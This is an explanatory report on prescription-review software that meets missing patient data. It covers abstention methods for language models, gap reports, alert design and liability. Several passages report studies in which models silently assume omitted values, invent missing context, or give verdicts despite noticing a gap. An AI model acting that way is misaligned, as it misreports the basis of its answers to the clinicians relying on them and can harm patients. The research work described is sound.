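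A useful starting point is how often the missing data change a prescription. The Dutch pharmacists who looked up extra information for DOAC prescriptions changed 5% of them. At that rate, a search is worthwhile if preventing an average error is worth more than 20 times the effort of the search. But the rate should be much higher for patients close to a dosing threshold.

Code should apply whatever limits the developers choose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the prompt gave open language models both the probability that an answer was correct and the threshold for giving it. When the threshold rose by 40 percentage points, the probability at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 began to answer rose by only 7 to 31 points. Larger commercial models may do better, but ordinary code can easily compare two numbers.

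Software that ignores an unlikely value should also tell the pharmacist what it assumed, for example "full dose, assuming a weight above 25 kg". Otherwise it is imputing the missing value, even if the assumption is a good one.

### An urgent antibiotic and a repeat prescription

Waiting for a missing value can harm the patient, so the same gap can call for different responses. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious patch in the lung. These examples concern an uncertain diagnosis, but an uncertain dose also requires weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of acting on incomplete information.

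Suppose two patients each need a drug whose dose depends on kidney function. One is in hospital with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and needs an antibiotic, but the laboratory won't have a creatinine result for two hours. The other needs a repeat prescription for a long-term drug, and their last creatinine result is three years old. In both cases, we assume a 10% chance that a new result would lead to a lower dose. The other numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

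| | Urgent antibiotic | Repeat prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the dose is too high | 5 units (one dose) | 100 units (six months of doses) |
| Expected harm without the result | 0.5 units | 10 units |
| Cost of getting the result first | 50 units, mostly from delay | 3 units |
| Better choice | Give the first dose now | Get a blood test first |

For many antibiotics, a single excessive dose does little harm but months of excessive doses can do a lot, so the case for a blood test is stronger for a long-term prescription, even though it is less urgent.

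The first dose of the antibiotic may not depend on the missing result. Kidney function mainly affects how quickly the body clears a drug, so for many antibiotics only the doses after the first need adjusting. The software could then approve the first dose and report that the second one needs a creatinine result. To do this, it would have to check each dose separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole prescription.

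Urgency is a much weaker reason to skip the allergy check. A severe reaction could kill someone who is already very ill, and if the patient is awake or a relative is present, a nurse can ask about penicillin allergy in less than a minute. If nobody can answer, the doctor may have to choose between risking a reaction, delaying treatment and using a different antibiotic. Software should report that the allergy status is unknown and leave that choice to the doctor.

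Delaying a repeat prescription can also harm the patient. Someone with three weeks of tablets left has time for a blood test, but someone who takes their last anticoagulant tablet tonight could have a stroke if the prescription is delayed. The software can estimate how many tablets are left from the date and quantity of the last supply. If the patient is about to run out, the pharmacist might provide a week's supply and arrange the test in the meantime, as long as the gap report doesn't block the prescription.

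## Making the system withhold a verdict or ask

A model can have high confidence about a prescription because it has assumed a missing value. For the 82-year-old man with no kidney result, a model that assumes normal kidney function might give a 95% probability that ibuprofen is safe. A model can also have low confidence when the record contains every value the check needs, because the guidelines conflict.

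A model may give a verdict when it should withhold one or ask for missing information, and extra information can make this worse. Lawyers face a similar problem with clients who leave out facts, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites two experiments from 2025. In one, models assumed values for omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. In the other, models became more confident as they received more context, even though it was still not enough to answer the question.

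Developers have several ways to make software abstain, and they differ in whether they can catch an assumed value.

| Method | When the software withholds a verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot determine" option | The model chooses the option | Gaps that the model overlooks or fills |
| Confidence threshold | The model's confidence is below a set limit | Assumed values that the model is confident about |
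| Conformal prediction | More than one verdict is still plausible | Assumed values that the model is confident about |
| Answers restricted to supplied evidence | The supplied text does not support a verdict | Evidence that the search failed to find |
| Required fields checked by code | A required value or its source is absent | Data that nobody listed as required, and misread notes |
| Tools that fetch a value or ask for it | Neither a search nor a question produces the value | Gaps for which the model never uses the tool |

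### A "cannot determine" option

The simplest method is to let the model answer "cannot determine". *Knowing When to Abstain*, from January 2026, describes MedAbstain, a benchmark that tests how much this helps. It uses about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and AMBOSS, a private question bank. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact whose removal would most obscure the right answer, then rewrote the question without it. Both the complete and incomplete questions come with and without an option to abstain, making four versions of each.

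The table shows how often four of the models abstained on the licensing questions when they had the option and reasoned step by step.

| Model | Complete question | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.2% | 23.8% |
| Phi-4 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the difference is between models. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on most questions even when nothing was missing, and giving it the option to abstain lowered its accuracy on complete questions from 53% to 27%. Removing the key fact raised its abstention rate by only 11 percentage points.

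Human reviewers also looked at 49 questions with a fact removed, along with Qwen models' answers. They judged that abstaining was right for 38 of the questions. The models abstained on five of those (13%) and on two of the other 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the models missed most gaps.

The prompt may help explain why GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions never abstained in any condition. It included a statement that only one option was correct and an instruction to reason step by step and select that option. But the GPT results may also contain a mistake. GPT-4o's published accuracy is 58.30% both on the complete licensing questions and on the same questions without the key fact, which is an unlikely coincidence across some 700 questions.

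Newer models still differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tests models on Arctic science questions that include an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. A missing answer option isn't the same as a missing patient fact, so the result may not carry over to prescriptions. But a hospital that switched models could see its abstention rate change substantially without any change in its records.

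*ClinDet-Bench* points out that most abstention benchmarks assume missing information should lead to abstention. A high abstention rate on them could therefore include needless abstentions. A "cannot determine" option can't be the only safeguard, but it is still worth having because a model without one has to give a verdict or break the required format.

### Confidence thresholds

Another approach is selective prediction, in which software shows a model's output only when that output is expected to be reliable and passes the other cases to a person. The developer usually sets a minimum confidence. To estimate confidence, the developer can prompt the model for a confidence rating, or run it several times and measure how often the answers agree.

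*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) reports a test of both on real patients. Deprescribing means stopping drugs that may do more harm than good. The researchers gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o the records of 92 older emergency patients, who were taking 626 oral medications in total. The model first selected the published criteria that might apply to each drug, then used laboratory values, medical history and notes to decide whether the patient met them.

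GPT-4o did well at finding relevant criteria, but only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct. The researchers attributed 54.5% of errors to complicated conditions in the criteria and 39.3% to ambiguous clinical contexts, such as missing information. In one case, the model recommended stopping an antidepressant because it might disturb the heart's rhythm, although the patient had no electrocardiogram on record and no history of the problem. In another, it recommended stopping a thiazide, a blood pressure drug, without any current electrolyte results. The criterion required an electrolyte disturbance or a history of gout, but the model relied on the patient's chronic kidney disease instead.

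Selective prediction helped only a little. With confidence based on five repeated runs, the F1 score for recommendations ranged from 0.62 to 0.73, depending on how many cases the model deferred. With the confidence the model stated, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. The main problem was poor calibration. In the repeated runs, the model's confidence in a recommendation never fell below 54.5%, even when it was wrong, so a 50% threshold would have withheld nothing.

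Newer models may be better calibrated, but repeated runs can still reveal an assumption only if it varies from run to run. If the model assumes an abnormal electrocardiogram in all five runs, the answers agree and its confidence is high.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold so that the error rate stays below a set limit. It gives a group of plausible verdicts instead of a single one. The software can show the verdict if the group contains only one, and it abstains if there are several.

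Suppose a developer has 19 past prescriptions for which pharmacists have established the right verdict (full dose, lower dose or avoid). The model gives each possible verdict a probability. For each prescription, the developer calculates a score of 1 minus the probability of the right verdict, so a high score means the model did badly. The 18th smallest of the 19 scores is 0.80.

If a new prescription comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when ranked with the other 19. The chance that it will be 0.80 or lower is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%. So the software keeps every verdict with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

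| New prescription | Full dose | Lower dose | Avoid | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record, normal kidneys | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Full dose |
| Complete record, guidelines conflict | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Full dose, lower dose |
| No kidney result, model assumes normal kidneys | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Full dose |

The method correctly withholds a verdict in the second case. In the third, it approves the full dose because it works from the model's probabilities, which are the same as for a patient whose kidneys are known to be normal.

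The 90% guarantee is an average over all prescriptions, so it doesn't prevent this. If 5% of prescriptions lack a kidney result and the set misses the right verdict for every one of them, the method still reaches 90% overall as long as it covers about 95% of the rest. The developer could calibrate separately on prescriptions with no kidney result, but that requires software that can detect the missing result, and such software could report it directly.

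Conformal prediction detects some missing information, because a model often spreads its probability across more answers when a fact is absent. The MedAbstain developers used 30% of their questions for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. On the licensing questions, Phi-4's sets averaged 2.1 answers when the question was complete and 2.8 when the key fact was missing. However, a system that abstained whenever the set had more than one answer would also have withheld many answers to complete questions.

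The developers conclude that offering an option to abstain raises uncertainty more than removing information does. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because the added option is one more answer the set could contain.

### When a model notices the gap but answers anyway

Early results were discouraging for some developers who had hoped that models trained to reason through a problem before answering would be better at spotting missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, with no weight given for the dog.

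To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on questions with an answer, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often invented the missing context. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, even leading models of the time recognized almost none of the cases that called for abstention.

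The models' written reasoning often included doubts that did not appear in the final answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models detected missing information separately from how often they abstained. Before any extra training, the models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on such questions raised its abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, it detected the missing information 77.8% of the time, so it still answered many questions despite detecting that they lacked necessary information.

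Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if they judged it unanswerable. The training rewarded correct abstention and penalized abstaining on answerable questions. Afterward, the models abstained almost every time they noticed missing information. Rewarding shorter reasoning may also help, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

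This may also explain why reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.5's results in the experiment by Watanabe and colleagues, where the models only had to judge whether the information was sufficient and didn't have to interrupt a solution to point out a gap. For prescription review, a developer could make "Is there enough information to run this check?" a separate question and have code stop the review if the answer is no. Doing this with prompts alone would probably help less than training, but it is easy to try.

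### Restricting answers to supplied evidence

A developer can also tell the model to use only the evidence it receives and to abstain if that evidence is insufficient. *Confident but unsupported* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this for drug-induced liver injury. Five models rated the liver risk of 47 drugs. Each model rated each drug three times from its own knowledge and three times from a packet of PubMed abstracts, giving 1,410 responses.

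The packets contained no direct evidence of liver injury for 38 of the drugs. The table shows how often the models abstained on those 38, and how often they gave a definite risk category for the nine drugs with direct evidence.

| Model | Abstained, own knowledge | Abstained, restricted | Definite category when restricted, nine drugs with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 88.9% |
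| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 25.9% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the prompt gave the number of direct records and required the model to abstain or express uncertainty if that number was zero. A separate program had already found the gap, so the models only had to follow the rule. This is still useful for prescription review, where code can count missing values. Shi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek and Qwen without the count in the prompt, and the results stayed close to those with the full prompt.

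The restriction prevented some potentially dangerous reassurance. When the models relied on their own knowledge, each gave 6 to 12 confident low-risk ratings for drugs that reference databases list as harmful to the liver. With the restriction, four models gave none and Qwen gave one. Some of those ratings were reasonable, though. Two experts reviewed 24 low-risk answers from the unrestricted models. One considered all 24 risk categories reasonable, while the other disagreed with two and found the wording of a third answer too reassuring.

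The drawback was that the models gave no verdict on 38 of the 47 drugs. For five of the 38, a later check of PubMed found direct evidence that the search had missed, so the packets had covered only nine of the 14 drugs with such evidence. Even when given evidence, Qwen usually called the risk uncertain.

These gaps concerned knowledge about drugs, some of which a model can learn in training. A model cannot know a particular patient's creatinine unless someone supplies it, so restricting the model to the record makes even more sense for patient data. But telling it to use only the record may not be enough. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models abstained when the supplied text was incomplete, but they often made up answers when the question seemed answerable from general knowledge. In prescription review, a model might similarly assume that a 60-year-old has normal kidney function.

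### Required fields checked by code

Ordinary code can check whether a required value is there without relying on the model's confidence. The developer makes the model fill in a form for each check, with a field for every piece of patient data that the drug rule needs. For apixaban in atrial fibrillation, the serum creatinine part might look like this:

| Field | Example with a result | Example without one |
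|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.8 | Not found |
| Unit | mg/dL | Not found |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | Not found |
| Source text | "Creatinine 1.8 mg/dL" | Not found |

Code then compares the form with the record. It rejects a value if the source text isn't in the record, if the number isn't in the source text, or if the result is too old. The form must allow "not found", or the model will have to make up a value. If creatinine is "not found" and could change the dose, the code withholds the verdict, even if the model has written "dose appropriate" elsewhere in the form.

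Shi and colleagues used a simpler form, with a yes-or-no field for abstention and fields for the reason and sources. Code could confirm that every cited PubMed record was in the packet, but not that the record supported the risk rating. Prescription review has the same limit. If a note reads "mother's creatinine 1.8" and the system treats the value as the patient's, the quotation and number will still match the record.

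The other weakness is that the list of required data may be incomplete. If the developer leaves creatinine off the list for apixaban, the code will never flag it as missing. PharmGraph-Auditor instead has an LLM list the gaps while writing its final report, which may catch unusual requirements but is less certain than a fixed check. A system could use both, letting the code block a verdict and the LLM suggest further gaps for a pharmacist to consider.

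### Fetching the value or asking for it

The software often doesn't need to abstain if it can get the missing value itself. For the man with the ibuprofen prescription, it could query the laboratory system and, if it finds no result, ask the prescriber. The Dutch pharmacists usually found a kidney result when they looked for one, so automatic searches could find many missing values before a pharmacist reviews the prescription.

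Deciding when to ask is difficult for models. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models a choice between diagnosing, asking for one more piece of information, and handing the case to a clinician. The researchers revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the information in each of 50 artificial patient cases, without telling the models how much was hidden.

The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. After all the information had been revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. A pharmacist using a system like Qwen's could spend a lot of time on unnecessary questions. Some of these questions may have been reasonable, since the models weren't told that nothing was left, but a human doctor might have had nothing more to ask.

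Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. It made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after getting the item it had asked for, compared with 57.1% after getting a random item from the same case. The difference was not clearly statistically significant, and the chosen items did not reliably make its diagnoses more accurate. Getting an answer to its question may therefore make a model more willing to decide without improving its accuracy.

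In prescription review, code can avoid much of this problem. If a dosing rule needs creatinine and the record has none, the code can search for it without waiting for the model to request it. The code can also stop the model from requesting a value that wouldn't affect the verdict. The search should return a clear status, because a model may treat an empty reply as a normal result.

The software also needs separate outcomes for asking and deferring. A missing creatinine result calls for a search or a blood test. If the record is complete but the guidelines conflict, another test won't help, and the case should go to a pharmacist.

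### Choosing a method

A hospital with structured data should let code decide whether a check can go ahead. Code can look up age, weight, creatinine and the indication exactly, search linked systems for anything missing, and calculate whether the missing value could change the verdict. No language model should be able to overrule the result. If the fields lack a value, an LLM can then look for it in the notes, and the code can check the LLM's quotations against the original text.

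Such a hospital can still use confidence thresholds for a different problem, flagging cases where the model's confidence is low because a note is ambiguous or a condition such as "severe liver impairment" is vague. It could set those thresholds with conformal prediction if it has a few hundred cases with reliable answers from pharmacists. It would need to recalibrate whenever it changed models.

Writing the rules takes the most work, so the hospital could begin with drugs for which a missing value is common and dangerous, such as anticoagulants. For other drugs, it could give an LLM the drug label, let it answer "cannot determine", and tell pharmacists that this check is less reliable.

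A hospital that has patient data only in notes has to rely on a model to find it, so it should keep that task separate from the verdict. The model would first search the notes for each required item and return the value, its date and a quotation, or "not found". Code would check the model's output and stop the review if a value that matters was missing. Otherwise, the software would apply the dosing rule, using code where the rule is precise and an LLM where it needs judgment.

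Suppose a note for the man with the ibuprofen prescription reads "bloods fine last month". A model asked directly for a verdict might well take this to mean normal kidney function and approve the drug. With the form, it might return a creatinine of 0.9 and quote the note, but the code would reject the value because the quotation contains no number. The pharmacist would then see the quotation and a report that creatinine is missing. The quotation suggests that a laboratory may have a recent result.

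This design will miss some errors, such as an accurate quotation about the wrong person, and it will sometimes reject a real value because the model changed a word in the quotation. Running a second model on the same notes would catch some misreadings, and a pharmacist could review any disagreements between the two. None of the studies above tested the whole design on prescriptions, so a hospital should test it on its own notes before using it.

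## Writing the gap report and sending it to the right person

Once software finds that a missing creatinine result could change a dose, someone has to get the result. That person needs to know exactly which result to get and how long they have.

### What to include

Suppose the 82-year-old woman on apixaban needs a repeat prescription. She weighs 71 kg, and her latest creatinine result is from March 2025, which is past the hospital's 12-month limit. A useful gap report might look like this:

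> The software has not checked the dose of apixaban 5 mg twice a day because it found no serum creatinine result from the past 12 months when it searched the pharmacy record and the hospital laboratory on 2 December 2026. The latest result is 1.3 mg/dL, from 11 March 2025. Under the April 2025 US label for apixaban in atrial fibrillation, a patient who meets two criteria needs the lower dose, and this patient already meets one (age). The right dose is 5 mg if her creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL and 2.5 mg if it is 1.5 or more. Dr Lewis, the prescriber, can order a blood test. The result is needed by 11 December, when the patient's current tablets run out, and the prescription stays open in the meantime. If there is no result by 10 December, Dr Lewis decides what to supply until there is one. The allergy, interaction and duplicate checks are complete, with no problem found.

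A poor version of the same report is much shorter:

> WARNING: Renal function unknown. Apixaban may be unsafe in renal impairment. Check renal function before proceeding. [Cancel order] [Override]

A pharmacist who reads "renal function" might look for a creatinine clearance instead of a serum creatinine. Even with the right result, the pharmacist would have to look up the threshold. The poor version also leaves out the old result of 1.3, which is close enough to the threshold to justify a new test.

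The buttons are also a problem, because cancelling the order could leave the woman without an anticoagulant, and overriding the warning means nobody looks for the result.

The good version includes the date of the label because labels change. Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, propose storing every statement about a drug with its source document and version, so that a pharmacist can trace it. They also consider it worth recording when a label doesn't answer a question. An example would be the apixaban label, which gives no dose for moderate liver impairment. The project is at an early stage and has curated material for five drugs.

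In its guidance on clinical decision support software, dated 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers list the required data, explain how to obtain them, and show clinicians any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". Such software can stay outside US medical device regulation if it meets four criteria, and these steps are meant to satisfy the one requiring that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet this criterion in other ways.

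The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends leading with the information that matters most to the decision. The sample report is probably too long to show in full every time, so the screen could show the drug, the missing result and the deadline, with the rest one click away.

### Choosing the recipient

The report should go to whoever can supply the missing item. A ward nurse can weigh a patient, but often only the prescriber knows the reason for a drug. The best time to ask is while the prescriber is still writing the prescription, because a pharmacist who needs the reason later may have to phone the prescriber. If the missing item is a blood result and the laboratory is already testing the sample, the software can wait and send a report only if the result is late.

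Existing alerts often reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompted hospital doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. A similar alert appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record of someone in hospital.

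Each report also needs one person responsible for it. If the pharmacist and the prescriber both receive it, each may assume the other has ordered the test. The software could assign the report to the prescriber, show the pharmacist that it is still open, and reassign it if nobody responds in time.

Developers should be careful about sending messages to patients, because the FDA treats software that gives patients recommendations as a medical device. A text asking a woman for her weight probably isn't a recommendation, but one advising her to skip apixaban until she has a blood test would be.

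### Notes, alerts, required fields and blocks

| Delivery | How it works | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive note | Appears beside the prescription | Gaps that can wait | Nobody reads it |
| Interrupting alert | The clinician must respond before continuing | Gaps that could change today's dose | Clinicians dismiss it out of habit |
| Required field | The clinician cannot submit the order with the field empty | Facts the prescriber already knows, such as the indication | False entries |
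| Block | The order cannot go ahead until someone supplies the value or releases it | Rare gaps where a guess could be very dangerous | Delayed treatment |

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, give some idea of how much the method matters. They studied 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The system had three levels of alert:

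- A reminder needed no response, and 0.99% of these prescriptions were stopped.
- A warning required the doctor to revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it, and 54.2% were stopped.
- A mandatory alert required a revision, and 96.91% were stopped.

The type of alert doesn't fully explain these differences. The hospital assigned each problem to a level, so the reminders may have covered problems that doctors considered minor. For example, doctors rarely changed their minds about an indication, and the hospital stopped only 1.7% of prescriptions flagged for an inappropriate one, compared with 67.8% of those flagged for dose or frequency.

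Other evidence favours alerts that interrupt clinicians. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023), they responded much more to prompts that interrupted them than to ones that didn't. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review from 2025, found positive results for passive alerts too, but none of those studies was randomized.

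Clinicians still dismiss many of the alerts that interrupt them. The same review cites an older estimate that they override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, also puts the upper end above 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss valid alerts.

The number of alerts may be part of the cause. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of NHS hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than ten. But the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, so the study can't show that the alerts were responsible.

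A clinician who overrides an alert may still be acting on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert recommending treatment for high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it more than half the time, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those would be good responses to a gap report. The software should offer choices such as "test ordered" and "will ask the patient", and keep the report open until the missing value arrives.

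But some overrides are dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) compared appropriate and inappropriate overrides. For kidney alerts, there were 30.8 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. The difference may be exaggerated if the people judging the overrides knew the patients' outcomes. Even so, it is a good reason not to hide an important kidney alert among trivial ones.

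### The warfarin trial

Warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who also takes the antibiotic co-trimoxazole (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole). A randomized trial led by Brian Strom tested an alert that nearly blocked orders for the combination. The trial began in August 2006 and assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either this alert or standard practice.

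The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-block group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for co-trimoxazole. None came to harm, though the researchers considered the delays clinically important.

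At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have been successful anyway. The near-block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders, or 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether that was worth the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial's main measure doesn't show. A harmful delay could also count as a success under that measure, because a clinician who gave up on an urgent order didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes either.

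Missing data are usually a weaker reason for a block than a known interaction. In the trial, the software had detected that the patient would be getting both drugs, whereas a missing creatinine result means only that the dose might be wrong. The Dutch pharmacists changed 5% of the DOAC prescriptions for which they sought extra data. At that rate, a block would hold up 19 prescriptions that needed no change for each one that did.

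Later work on blocks doesn't settle how often they delay treatment. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the alerts. The system saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. However, a duplicate blood test is seldom as urgent as a drug. The Shanghai study covered drugs, but its main measure was whether a prescription went out, so its high rate for mandatory alerts could include some harmful delays.

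Blocking the prescription makes most sense when nobody can work out a safe dose without the missing value and someone nearby can supply it quickly, such as a child's weight for a drug dosed by the kilogram. Even then, clinicians need a fast way to release the drug in an emergency.

### Required fields and false entries

Hospitals already use alerts for missing basic data. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where one of the eleven alert types flagged patients with no documented weight and height. A required field is stricter than an alert because the prescriber has to enter something.

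What people enter in a mandatory field may not be useful. At an American hospital that made the allergy reaction field mandatory, half the entries listed the reaction as "unknown". An "unknown" entry is still much safer than an invented reaction.

There seem to be no good measurements of how often staff invent a weight, allergy status or indication to get past a required field. The worry is realistic because clinicians find many ways around record systems. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* gives the example of ordering the wrong drug so that the resulting alert will suggest the right one.

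A false value can do more damage than an empty field. If a doctor enters 70 kg for a patient nobody has weighed, the software will use that weight to check the dose. The field should therefore accept "not yet weighed" and label estimates as estimates. A hospital could also check whether 70 kg becomes far more common than 69 or 71 kg after the field becomes compulsory. If it does, some staff are probably guessing.

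### One missing result, five alerts

Suppose a man with no creatinine result takes metformin, tenofovir and edoxaban, and a doctor prescribes an antibiotic whose dose also depends on kidney function. A system that reports each check separately could send four alerts about his drugs and a fifth from the check for special populations, even though one blood test could supply the missing result for all five.

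To avoid this, the software can process the gaps in the following order:

1. Remove any gap that could not change a verdict.
2. Merge gaps that the same action would close, and list the affected drugs under the missing item.
3. Apply the strictest requirement. If one check accepts a result from the past year and another needs one from the past month, request the newer result.
4. Decide whether the merged request is worth the effort, and rank it against the patient's other gaps.

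The fourth step has to come after the second. Suppose a blood test for creatinine costs 2 units and would prevent an expected 1.0 units of harm from the first drug, 0.8 from the second and 0.7 from the third. The total of 2.5 units justifies the test, but software that compared cost and benefit separately for each drug would not request it.

The report should rank gaps by how much harm could occur before the clinician's next chance to act. A blank allergy field before a penicillin injection belongs at the top. An overdue weight measurement for an adult with a month's supply of tablets can usually wait for the next appointment.

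Software also shouldn't keep sending the same report. In the tobacco study, postponing an alert saved clinicians no time, partly because the alert kept coming back. The researchers suggest a longer interval or a limit of two or three alerts per visit. Another gap report would make sense only when something has changed, for example if a new drug needs the same result or a deadline has passed.

A single rule change can add many alerts. When pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital corrected the children's dosing rule for a nasal spray, prescriptions flagged for its dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May 2024. Those alerts seem to have been useful, since the hospital stopped about 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason over the year. A new requirement for patient data could produce just as many reports with much less benefit. Before switching one on, a hospital could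 run it on the previous month's prescriptions to count the reports it would have generated.

### Who is responsible for an ignored report

The software can't be legally responsible, at least in England and Wales. *AI in healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Browne Jacobson, notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality there. A clinician who dismissed a clear and timely gap report would have to justify that decision, but the hospital or the manufacturer may also be at fault, and how to divide the responsibility is still unsettled.

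The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the UK government on 10 September. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out which risk controls each side is responsible for. The recommendations are partly meant to ensure that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

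Under such a contract, the manufacturer might be responsible for the accuracy of a gap report, and the hospital for sending it to someone with time to act on it. However, the recommendations are only advice, and the government is to respond separately. In the editorial *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, Marshall (2026) takes the Commission's report as confirmation that healthcare professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities when using AI.

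Pharmacists in China are responsible for prescription review, but the Shanghai system limited their control. If a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, an online pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the system issued it. Pharmacists ran out of time on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions they received, and 221 of those were issued. Doctors could also overrule a pharmacist's disapproval by documenting a reason. They overruled pharmacists 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions were issued.

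Thirty seconds is too short to phone a laboratory or weigh a patient. If a gap report had the same time limit, a pharmacist could be responsible for a kidney check that nobody had time to complete. If the deadline is missed, the report should instead go to another named person, who can choose a temporary supply if the patient needs the drug.

The FDA's guidance covers which software counts as a medical device. It doesn't address liability for mistakes, but it does affect how developers can deliver gap reports. Software is not exempt from device regulation if it is meant to direct a clinician's judgment or support an urgent decision. A block that a doctor cannot release might count as directing judgment, and a check on an antibiotic for sepsis would probably count as supporting an urgent decision. A developer planning either should expect device regulation to apply.

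Whatever the legal position, hospitals should record who received each gap report, when they opened it, what they did and whether the missing value arrived. Without that record, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a pharmacist ignored a clear request or received it after the patient had taken the drug. If the record shows that the pharmacist received 200 other reports that day, the hospital should reduce the number of reports as well as review the pharmacist's decision.

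## Testing whether a system reports the right gaps

Published results provide little evidence on whether review software reports the right gaps. PharmGraph-Auditor's developers did not score the gaps it listed, and Yang and colleagues discarded questions with missing information before testing their models. A hospital will probably have to build its own test, which should focus on how the software handles material gaps, meaning those that could change the verdict.

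### Building the cases

The simplest way to get cases with known gaps is to take complete records and delete one field at a time. Pharmacists then label each version according to whether the deletion could change the verdict. Suppose the 82-year-old woman on apixaban 5 mg weighs 71 kg and has a current creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Her record and a similar one could supply these cases:

| Version | Possible criteria met | Correct output |
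|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 1 | Dose is right |
| Weight deleted | 1 or 2 | Report the missing weight |
| Creatinine deleted | 1 or 2 | Report the missing creatinine |
| Creatinine deleted, patient aged 72 | 0 or 1 | Dose is right |

When the same result is missing for both patients, the system should report the gap for the older one and give a verdict for the younger one. Software that always reports empty fields, or never does, will get one of the two cases wrong.

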